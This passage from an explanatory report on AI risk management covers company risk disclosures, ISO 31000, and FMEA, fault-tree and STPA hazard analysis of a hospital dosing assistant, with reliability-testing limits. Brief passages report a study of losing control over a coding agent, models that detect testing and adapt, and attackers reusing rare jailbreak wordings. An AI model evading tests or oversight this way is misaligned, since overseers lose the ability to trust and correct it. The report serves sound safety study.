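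The researchers also found many "societal" risks, but that category includes cyberattacks and fraud, which often threaten the company itself. They cite a warning from the energy technology company Baker Hughes that attackers will use AI to strike more often and on a larger scale. They found no mention of AI harming the environment or of people losing work to it. However, they sampled only 50 companies, and some of the other 7,000 may have mentioned these harms.

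Larger companies mention AI more often. The Conference Board, a business research group, measured the share of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, that named AI as a material risk in their 10-Ks. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) reports 12% in 2023 and 72% in filings available by 15 August 2025. Fortune (2025) puts the 2024 figure at 58% and notes that the definition of AI used is broad enough to include robotics and automation.

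Most of the filings behind the 72% probably cover the same financial year as those behind the 43%, so company size and counting methods are more likely than timing to explain the difference. Reputational damage was the most common concern, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) puts the overall share at 83% by December 2025. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) documents a similarly rapid rise in the annual reports of British listed companies between 2020 and 2025.

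The Conference Board also ran the survey of 130 executives that Morrison summarises. Asked which AI risks mattered most to their own companies, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, while workforce and environmental risks ranked much lower. Yet 75% expected AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years. These answers are compatible because a worker who loses a job to AI bears most of the loss and the employer may save money, so H is large and r is small in the formula above.

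### Incidents that filings leave out

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared companies' filings with AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company reported it or if, in its next regular filing, the company warned of that type of risk.

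By this generous test, the companies disclosed half of the incidents. They disclosed 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after.

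Even if companies list few risks of any kind, that does not fully explain why so many social harms are missing from their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within each year and found that, by chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the social harms. They had actually warned of 1%. This gap is what one would expect if companies mainly disclose harms that someone can make them pay for. But the researchers could see only disclosures, not costs, so they could not tell whether the missing harms cost the companies nothing or the companies failed to report what they cost.

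Disclosure has also improved quickly in some areas. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or misrepresented a social group. Since then, they have failed to disclose only 3%. This category excludes economic losses, so it would not include the supermarket's rejected applicants.

A company's size matters as well. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company that large. If so, an injury that would be a material risk at a small company can go unmentioned at a big one.

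All of this evidence is limited because companies write their risk factors for investors and under threat of lawsuits, which encourages general warnings and discourages admissions. A company may keep careful track of harm to job applicants without mentioning it in a 10-K.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked beyond investor filings and read 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including documents on how they govern AI. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk at all. The risk acknowledged most often was discrimination, at 41%. Companies therefore do discuss harm to outsiders, at least where outsiders can complain or sue. None of the 100 acknowledged the risk that AI might concentrate power in the hands of those who control it, though a panel of 272 experts had rated this risk among the most severe.

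Across all 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between the experts' severity ratings and how often companies acknowledged a risk. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. With only 24 risks, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The experts' ratings are also forecasts, which may turn out wrong.

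### The case for starting from objectives

Enterprise risk management counts the benefits an organisation gives up by being cautious. Suppose the supermarket could buy a model with a 60% chance of saving $3 million a year in spoiled food. Turning it down means giving up an expected $1.8 million a year, and an assessor who lists only the model's possible harms would miss this. The AI RMF also allows for benefits, but under ISO 31000 a missed gain and a loss are both effects on an objective, and managers can enter them in the same register.

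A common scale also lets managers compare very different risks. The money to deal with a flooded warehouse, a strike or a biased model comes from the same budget, and without a common scale it may go to whichever department argues hardest. Even a crude scale can be useful, because it requires managers to write down assumptions, such as a 5% chance of a lawsuit, that someone else can challenge.

Reports in these terms also reach the people who control budgets. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after the law required operators to include their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite a similar finding that listed companies in Britain cut their emissions by about 8%, compared with similar European firms, once they had to publish them every year. These results are good reasons to report harm to boards and investors, but in both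 cases the companies had to report the injuries or emissions themselves, not just their effect on profits. The equivalent for the supermarket would be to report 2,000 wrongful rejections rather than a 5% chance of a claim.

An organisation can also adopt other people's safety or fair treatment as an objective, and many seem willing to. According to Morrison, 63% of the surveyed companies have AI principles or a framework for the whole enterprise, and 70% align their AI governance with NIST's AI RMF. But an organisation can drop a voluntary objective when it becomes expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to fine organisations for harms to other people, which would raise r. A 5% yearly chance of a $20 million fine would add $1 million to the hiring tool's expected cost and move it above the outage.

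### Aven's criticisms and the defenders' replies

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has criticised ISO's definition for years. In *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology* (2011), he reviewed the vocabulary behind ISO 31000 and concluded that it failed to define many key terms consistently and meaningfully. Readers can interpret "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in different ways. Read literally, it makes uncertainty the cause of the effect, but a server failure, not managers' uncertainty about it, would empty the supermarket's shelves.

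Aven also objected to making risk depend on objectives, because people may not have stated any and those affected by the same activity may want different things. The supermarket's applicants face a risk of wrongful rejection before the managers write down any objectives, and they would still face it if the managers removed employment law from the list. In 2009, Aven and the sociologist Ortwin Renn had proposed defining risk by the uncertainty and severity of an activity's consequences "with respect to something that humans value".

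Grant Purdy, who helped write ISO 31000, defended the definition in *ISO 31000:2009—Setting a New Standard for Risk Management* (2010). He welcomed the shift of attention from events to their effects, particularly on objectives. This shift is useful in practice because a team that only asks what could go wrong may list hundreds of possible events without learning which of them matter.

Defenders of ISO's definition can answer the point about missing objectives by reading "objectives" broadly. ISO's notes allow objectives of many kinds and at many levels, and people have aims they never write down. People who live below a dam want to avoid a flood even if their council has no written strategy. On this reading, objectives are very close to Aven and Renn's "something that humans value", and much of the disagreement is about wording.

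The dispute over whose objectives count is harder to settle. Aven and Renn's "humans" include the rejected applicants, whereas under ISO 31000 the organisation chooses the objectives. Defenders of the standard can point out that, under it, organisations should also consult stakeholders and consider the consequences for them when evaluating a risk. This is a safeguard if managers take it seriously, but the supermarket could consult applicants, note their $6 million loss and leave its threshold unchanged. The European Union rejected this organisation-centred approach for the standards that support its AI Act.

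In his review of the standard, *ISO 31000:2009—The New International Standard on Risk Management* (2010), Matthew Leitch made a different complaint, that it contains little about probability, data and models. This matters for the supermarket because its lawyers' 5% estimate decided whether the board would discuss the hiring tool. Under ISO 31000, the lawyers should state their confidence in that figure, but the standard gives no method for arriving at it. Defenders can reply that a general guideline should leave methods to more specialised standards, and ISO and IEC publish one on assessment techniques, IEC 31010.

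### The revision of ISO 31000

ISO began revising the standard on 11 October 2024. Its technical committee on risk management opened the committee draft for study on 7 January 2026, according to ISO's project record, and the comment period closed on 1 March. A committee draft normally becomes a draft international standard, on which national standards bodies vote, so the definition of risk could still change.

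The same committee has a working group on societal risk management, which ISO lists separately from the group revising ISO 31000. ISO's entry for the new draft still uses the 2018 description of the standard's scope, "managing risk faced by organizations".

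## Tracing the path from hazard to harm

Safety engineers need to know why the supermarket's hiring tool rejected capable people so that they can decide where to intervene, whereas the lawyers could estimate the cost of a discrimination claim without knowing. In hazard analysis, the engineers start with a description of the system and produce a list of hazards, each with its causes and a measure to control it.

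Engineers disagree about where to look for the causes of harm. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis, which grew out of American military and space engineering, start from things that break or go wrong. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method based on the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, also covers cases where every part works as designed and someone still gets hurt.

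Suppose a hospital ward uses an AI assistant to recommend doses of an antibiotic. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so patients whose kidneys work poorly need less of it. An electronic scale sends each patient's weight to the medical record, and the laboratory adds kidney test results. The assistant uses both to recommend a dose. Separate warning software alerts the doctor if the dose exceeds that patient's limit. The doctor approves or changes the dose, and a nurse gives it. An engineer who left the laboratory out of this description would probably overlook the possibility that test results could arrive late.

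### Failure modes and effects analysis

In FMEA, engineers list what each part of a system has to do and how it could fail to do it. Each way of failing is a failure mode. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, break the method into seven steps, in which engineers list the functions, failure modes, effects, causes and existing controls, calculate a priority number, and plan what to do about the highest numbers. The priority number is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10:

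priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Rismani and colleagues describe the third rating as the likelihood of detecting the failure, but the formula only makes sense if 10 means that staff would almost never notice it. With invented ratings, part of the ward's FMEA might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
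| Warning software | Shows no alert | Doctor may approve an overdose | 8 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Scale | Records pounds as kilograms | Dose about 2.2 times too high | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Assistant | Recommends no dose | Doctor works out the dose by hand | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The engineers would start with the warning software. They gave the scale's error a 4 for detection because they expected the software to catch it.

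The priority number is convenient but crude. A failure that could kill a patient (10 × 2 × 3) gets the same score of 60 as a minor nuisance that happens more often and is harder to spot (3 × 5 × 4). Engineers also fill in the table one part at a time, which makes it easy to miss problems that involve two parts.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, engineers choose one outcome they want to prevent and work backwards to its causes, which they join with "and" and "or". The outcome here is an overdose, T. Assume that the doctor questions a dose only when a warning appears. An overdose then requires an excessive recommendation and a warning that doesn't stop it:

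T = (W or M) and (S or D)

W is a wrong patient weight in the record, and M is a model that recommends too high a dose from correct data. S is a breakdown of the warning software, and D is a doctor who overrides the warning. In the tree, any one of four pairs of events is enough to cause an overdose: W and S, W and D, M and S, or M and D. Engineers call these smallest sufficient combinations minimal cut sets, and Touzet and colleagues recommend using them to decide which weaknesses to study and fix first.

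While drawing the tree, the engineers notice that the warning software takes the patient's weight from the same record as the assistant. If the weight is 2.2 times too high, so is the limit, and no warning appears. The tree becomes:

T = W or (M and S) or (M and D)

A single wrong weight is now enough to cause an overdose. The engineers raise the scale's detection rating in their FMEA from 4 to 9, which increases its priority number from 96 to 216 and puts it at the top of the list. If they knew the probability of each event, they could also calculate the chance of an overdose and compare it with a numerical target.

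### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson proposed a new model of accidents in the early 2000s, and developed STPA from it with John Thomas. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA is based on the idea that most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component. STPA has four steps.

The analysts first list losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. On the ward, these could be an injury from too much of the drug and an untreated infection. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) quotes the method's handbook, which defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. This is narrower than Guide 51's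 "potential source of harm". In the café, an STPA analyst would list "a hot kettle stands within reach of customers" rather than the boiling water, because the owner can control where the kettle stands but not who comes in. On the ward, the hazards are that a patient receives more of the drug than the kidneys can clear, and that a patient receives too little or receives it too late.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what directs each part of the system and what information they get back. The doctor controls the treatment by approving doses, and learns from kidney tests how the patient is coping. Software can be a controller too. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses software that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. Doctors are at the top of the diagram if they may ignore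 the alarm, but the same software moves above them if the hospital requires them to act on it.

In the third step, the analysts take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For "the doctor approves a dose", the results might be:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example on the ward | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The doctor waits for a missing weight and approves nothing | Too little, too late |
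| Someone takes it and it causes a hazard | The doctor approves a full dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing | Too much |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The doctor approves the dose before the morning's kidney test is back | Too much |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The doctor approves five days of treatment and nobody reviews it when the kidneys get worse | Too much |

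In the last step, they work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a patient had a kidney test yesterday morning and the kidneys began to fail overnight. The assistant reads the latest result on file and recommends a dose that would have been right when the test was taken. The warning software uses the same result, so it shows no alert. The screen doesn't show the date of the test, and the doctor, who has seen hundreds of sensible recommendations, approves the dose. The patient gets an overdose even though the scale, the laboratory, the assistant and the warning software all worked as specified.

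This overdose doesn't appear in the fault tree. An engineer could easily add "kidney test out of date", but would have to think of it first, and the STPA prompt about timing makes that more likely. The fault tree, however, shows exactly which combinations of events are sufficient to cause an overdose. An STPA team might also have found the shared weight record, but the method wouldn't have shown that this one error was enough by itself.

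The engineers can now put the results of both methods in one list:

| Hazard | Cause | Control | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much | The scale records pounds as kilograms | A nurse confirms the weight on admission | Staff reweigh 20 patients a month on a second scale |
| Too much | The kidneys get worse after the last test | The assistant gives no dose if the test is more than 12 hours old | Engineers enter a fictitious patient with an old test |
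| Too little, too late | The assistant gives no dose and nobody orders a new test | Each refusal sends a request to the laboratory | Staff count refusals that have no new test within two hours |

The last row exists only because of the control in the row above it. Controls can create hazards, so engineers have to repeat the analysis after adding them.

### Harm from a system that works as designed

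Car makers faced the same problem with driver assistance, and ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses it. The older ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that aren't good enough for the situation and from misuse the maker could have foreseen. For example, a camera with no fault may not recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box, and a driver may trust a lane-keeping system on a road it cannot handle.

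Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They make known hazardous scenarios safer by improving the function or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones by testing and by driving on real roads. The unknown hazardous scenarios are much like the entry N + 1 that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the ward's engineers could reason the same way and search old patient records for cases the assistant would get wrong.

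As with the health-care score, an engineer could blame the specification. If the hospital had required "a dose suited to the patient's kidneys at the moment of approval", relying on the old kidney test would have led to a failure to meet that requirement, which an engineer using FMEA could have listed. But to write the requirement, the hospital would have needed to know that kidney function can change faster than the laboratory tests it. Engineers use STPA and ISO 21448 to discover requirements of this kind.

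### Khlaaf's case against component methods

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more fundamentally to using FMEA and fault trees for AI. These methods suit hardware, which tends to fail at random as parts wear out. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, can run a thousand pumps and measure how often the motors stop. Software failures, by contrast, are systematic. In Khlaaf's example, two processes in a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. That fault comes from the design, so the program will fail whenever the same conditions recur, until someone changes the design.

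Khlaaf argues that methods built on the assumption of random failure won't uncover the design problems that make AI systems fail. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. They can inspect every line of the dose assistant's code and still not know what it will recommend for an unusual patient. Khlaaf therefore recommends starting with methods for whole systems, such as the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E, and adding techniques such as STPA for problems that arise from interactions.

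The argument is strongest against the numerical ratings. An occurrence rating of 3 for a worn motor can come from test data, but the same rating for a model's mistakes depends on which patients come in. The argument is weaker against the search for causes, which doesn't require failure rates. For example, Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. In one branch, a platform's recommendation algorithm amplifies the false content, which it could do while working as its designers intended. Engineers can therefore include events that involve no malfunction in a fault tree, if they think of them. Khlaaf also accepts FMEA for finding defects in components, as part of a wider assessment.

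### Tests of the methods on AI

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They then asked participants how they would apply the methods to systems they had assessed.

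The participants agreed that either method would bring structure to work that was often improvised. Many already knew something like FMEA but noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how people use a system. STPA seemed better at this but harder to learn, and participants wanted evidence that it worked before their companies invested in it. These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis.

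Rismani, Dobbe and Moon did carry out full analyses. Besides the sepsis software, which a Dutch hospital was developing, they studied a Canadian project on automatic insulin dosing and the use of image generators to draw storyboards for videos. The insulin system resembles the ward's assistant, except that no doctor approves each dose. The learning algorithm and the pump are the controllers, and one unsafe action is the pump failing to release enough insulin at the right time.

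For the clinical use of the sepsis software, they found twelve unsafe control actions, including late alarms and so many alarms that doctors stop paying attention. An audit of the model alone might find its accuracy acceptable and miss the risk that doctors will trust it too much. They also added a type of causal scenario that STPA analysts don't usually consider, in which developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it while the safeguards stay the same. The hospital was running the software only in the background, without doctors acting on its output, so nobody could check whether the predicted problems would occur.

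More recent studies apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for overseeing an AI agent inside a company, as a worked example, and concluded that the method can reveal causes that unstructured discussion may miss. Mylius also cites a pilot study of service reliability at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Doing the analysis at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

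Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study how an AI company could lose control of the changes a coding agent makes to its software and infrastructure. They rejected fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no failed part or clear trigger. In one of their STPA scenarios, staff correctly decide to stop the agent, but a slow approval procedure delays the order until it is too late. They used another method, which traces how ordinary variations in people's work combine, to describe how safeguards could weaken over months as staff grant exceptions and reviewers have more and more code to check.

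They based the analysis on public documents about a generic company, and say other analysts might draw the diagrams differently. They also declined to rank the hazards, because the data needed to estimate their likelihood and severity are not public. A manager who could fund only three safeguards would therefore need more evidence to decide which three.

Hazard analysis increasingly involves AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help people do STPA. The hazards include the tool failing to log a request to the model and emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors. If the ward's engineers used such a tool, they could get a convincing list of hazards with no record of how the tool produced it.

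These studies show that analysts can use STPA to identify plausible hazards in AI systems, but not that it finds more of the important hazards than other methods do. In none of them did separate teams analyze the same AI system using different methods. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon did compare STPA with FMEA on image generators and preferred STPA, but they judged the comparison themselves.

The timing of an analysis also matters. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) that researchers have proposed for advanced AI. Most of these rely on tests of a finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced hazards throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument for their safety. On the ward, an analysis during design could have prompted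 the designers to show the date of the kidney test on the screen, with almost no extra work.

### Models with no single intended use

All these methods require a description of what the system is for. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a tool from automated driving called the operational design domain, a statement of the conditions a system is built for. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf's version for AI covers the area of application, the people involved, the technical route by which a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in each combination of these.

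One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer image classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. The trigger is its use on non-white skin, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. For the dose assistant, the statement might limit use to adults on one ward, a single antibiotic, patients with a recent kidney test and times when a doctor is on duty. Each condition raises a practical question, such as what the assistant will do when the patient is 12 years old. Writing "adults only" doesn't prevent its use for children, so the hospital would also have to block the assistant from recommending doses for them.

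Suppose a busy doctor ignores the assistant and asks a general chatbot for the dose. The chatbot's developer has no list of wards, drugs or patients to work from. Some of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 were already asking how FMEA or STPA could work for a model with no defined application, or with many. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Rismani and colleagues took a similar approach to image generators in their case studies. They found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they analysed how one storyboard is made and published, a process in which people control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

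This makes the analysis manageable, but it covers only the uses someone has decided to assess, which probably don't include the doctor's question to the chatbot. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. When one company adapts another's model, it also becomes less clear who is the developer, the supplier or the user, and there is no standard way to record which company is responsible for what.

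Ziosi and colleagues describe an alternative by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who start from the features of a model, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and what its setting allows it to do. An analyst might note that the chatbot can give standard doses, words its answers confidently and has no access to the patient's kidney test. Those features are enough to identify a dosing hazard, even if nobody has listed hospitals as a use. The analyst still wouldn't know how often doctors ask such questions or whether a pharmacist checks the answers. The developer is better placed to analyze the model's features and the hospital to analyze its own wards, so each would need information from the other.

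### Discrimination and trust as hazards

The health-care score that passed over sicker Black patients did harm without failing, so FMEA would have been a poor way to find the harm. STPA is more promising because a loss in STPA can involve anything that stakeholders value. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon include losses of privacy, comfort, autonomy and diversity in their analyses, alongside deaths and injuries.

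Discrimination can fit this format well. Suppose the dose assistant's training data included few patients from one ethnic group, and the model overestimates how well their kidneys work. The loss is that patients from this group receive worse care than others. The hazard is that the ward uses the model when nobody has measured its error for this group. The hospital can control that hazard by measuring the error before it uses the model for the group, and by comparing results between groups afterwards.

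Khlaaf also describes bias as a hazard, using the example of a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms or benefits different groups. Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The example shows that the format works for bias, but the likelihood is only an illustration, and Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate it.

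Loss of trust is harder to describe this way. Touzet and colleagues list loss of public trust among the hazards of an AI system that allocates public services. They give opaque decisions as the cause and civil unrest as the possible accident. Others might call the loss of trust a harm in itself. An STPA analyst can accept either view but has to find something that a controller can change, such as "staff do not tell patients that an AI system recommended the dose" rather than "patients distrust the hospital." No single controller could have prevented a decline in trust caused by news stories about dozens of hospitals.

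Practitioners had similar doubts in 2022. Some asked how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm, and an ethicist warned that analysts would end up using inadequate proxies for social phenomena. Ziosi and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Karen Yeung, report that harm to fundamental rights is still difficult to express in terms of risk, both conceptually and in practice.

Roel Dobbe, who co-wrote the case studies, has argued for the system-wide approach since at least 2022. Khlaaf credits his *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with explaining in detail why reliable components are not enough to make AI safe. In the case studies, Dobbe and his co-authors respond to the doubts about social harms. They argue that because analysts must list the losses first, people can see which harms are missing and object. The control structure then shows who could have prevented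 each harm, which makes it harder to blame everything on the training data or on one developer.

They concede that describing relationships as control and feedback leaves out much of how people influence one another and make decisions together. They also accept that the method cannot force careless analysts to include social harms, and suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

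Rismani and colleagues identified a further limit in the interview study. FMEA or STPA might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but neither can settle whether anyone should automate such a judgement. An STPA team could get close to that question if the people affected listed being classified at all as a loss, since the only way to prevent it would be not to run the software. Whether that loss is included depends on who writes the list. In Mylius's worked example, all six losses belong to the AI company, including lost intellectual property, lost productivity and damage to its reputation, although Mylius notes that a full analysis could add other people's losses. Carlucci and colleagues also defined losses from the developer's side and acknowledged that this appears to understate the stakes for society.

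## Failure probabilities and reliability targets

Hazard analysis shows how an overdose could happen on the ward, but not how often one will. Safety engineers decide how dependable a safeguard has to be by starting from a rate of harm that somebody has judged tolerable and working back to the highest failure rate they can allow.

### From a tolerable harm rate to a failure target

Suppose the hospital will tolerate one serious injury from an overdose in 1,000 years. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose about once a year, and a patient who receives one has a 1 in 5 chance of serious injury. The doctor questions a dose only when a warning appears, so everything depends on the warning software. The highest failure probability the engineers can accept is

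f = H / (D × h) = 0.001 / (1 × 0.2) = 0.005

where H is the tolerable number of injuries a year, D the number of dangerous recommendations a year, and h the chance that one of them causes a serious injury. The software may miss no more than one dangerous dose in 200.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers count failures per demand for a safeguard that has to act once a year or less, like the warning software, and failures per hour for one that works more often or all the time, like the controller of an insulin pump.

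| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure per demand | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The warning software needs SIL 2 but may not reach it, because it uses the same weight record as the assistant. If a wrong weight causes one in ten of the dangerous recommendations, the software misses all of those. It then fails on 10% of demands, which is too many even for SIL 1.

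Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate failure rates only for random hardware failures. Software fails systematically, so the standard instead prescribes development methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. Software can therefore meet SIL 3 without anyone having measured its failure rate at 1 in 10,000.

Aviation has a stricter target for the worst events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by one aircraft.

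European guidance on the same requirement, AMC 25.1309, explains the figure. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

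### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any one hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

Testers who see no failures want to rule out a failure rate of p or worse. They can do this with 95% confidence if a system that bad would get through the test no more than 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

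The same formula applies to failures per demand. To show that the warning software misses fewer than one dangerous dose in 200, the engineers need it to catch about 600 in a row, a test they could run in an afternoon with simulated patients. Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 342 years. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

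Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to track how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but at such low failure rates this also takes far too long. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. Two versions that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence would take the same impossibly long tests. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already run 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

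Littlewood and Strigini show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an engineer starts with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of doing so for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running another million without one is about 1 in 1,000. To justify more confidence, the engineer needs strong evidence from outside the test.

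*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND study, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles an hour around the clock. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so robotaxi operators can measure the rate of minor crashes far sooner.

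Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. In aviation, for example, an airliner must be designed so that no single failure can bring it down, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can yet give comparable guarantees for advanced AI, because nobody designs a model's internal logic.

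### Why the calculation breaks down for learned models

The 3/p rule assumes that tests are independent, that test conditions match real use, that the system stays the same, and that nobody is trying to make it fail. These assumptions roughly hold for a pump motor, but they may all be false for an AI model.

Suppose testers run 3,000 cases on the dose assistant but create them by varying the records of 30 patients. If the assistant gets either all of a patient's variations right or all of them wrong, the testers have effectively run only 30 tests. If it makes no errors, they can rule out an error rate above 1 in 10, but they may think they have ruled out one above 1 in 1,000. Failures in use are not independent either, because every hospital with the same model gets the same mistake, whereas worn motors break one at a time. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic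 Risk Assessment for AI*, warn of harms that accuracy tests miss but that emerge when many copies of a system make the same kind of decision.

The error rate also depends on who the patients are. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error in 1 in 10,000 ordinary cases and 1 in 100 cases of kidney failure. If 1% of the test patients have kidney failure, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000. If the hospital moves the assistant to a ward where 20% of patients have kidney failure, the rate rises to about 1 in 480, although the model has not changed.

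In practice, models change. A developer that replaces its model every month has about 730 hours to observe each version in service. Running 10,000 copies gives 7.3 million hours of operation, enough to show a failure rate below about 4 in 10 million per hour but far too few to show one below one in a billion. Some evidence carries over from one version to the next if engineers know what changed and what it affects, but that is much easier to establish for a redesigned bolt than for a retrained model. New instructions or a new software tool can also alter a model's behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

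Attackers can make a rare failure common. Suppose only one wording in a million gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary users will almost never hit on it, and a test with random prompts will probably miss it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it, and the failure rate is close to 100% for anyone who copies it. Developers hire people to attack their models before release, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that such a team can prove that a dangerous ability exists but not that one is absent. They add that this testing is becoming less effective because some models can detect that they are being tested and adapt.

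Testing is still useful despite these problems. A few thousand varied and realistic cases can show that the dose assistant makes dangerous errors less than once in 1,000 times on a particular ward, which is worth knowing for many uses. But testers cannot use that result to claim an error rate of one in a billion, or to claim the same rate for a ward, version of the assistant or attacker they did not test.

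### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

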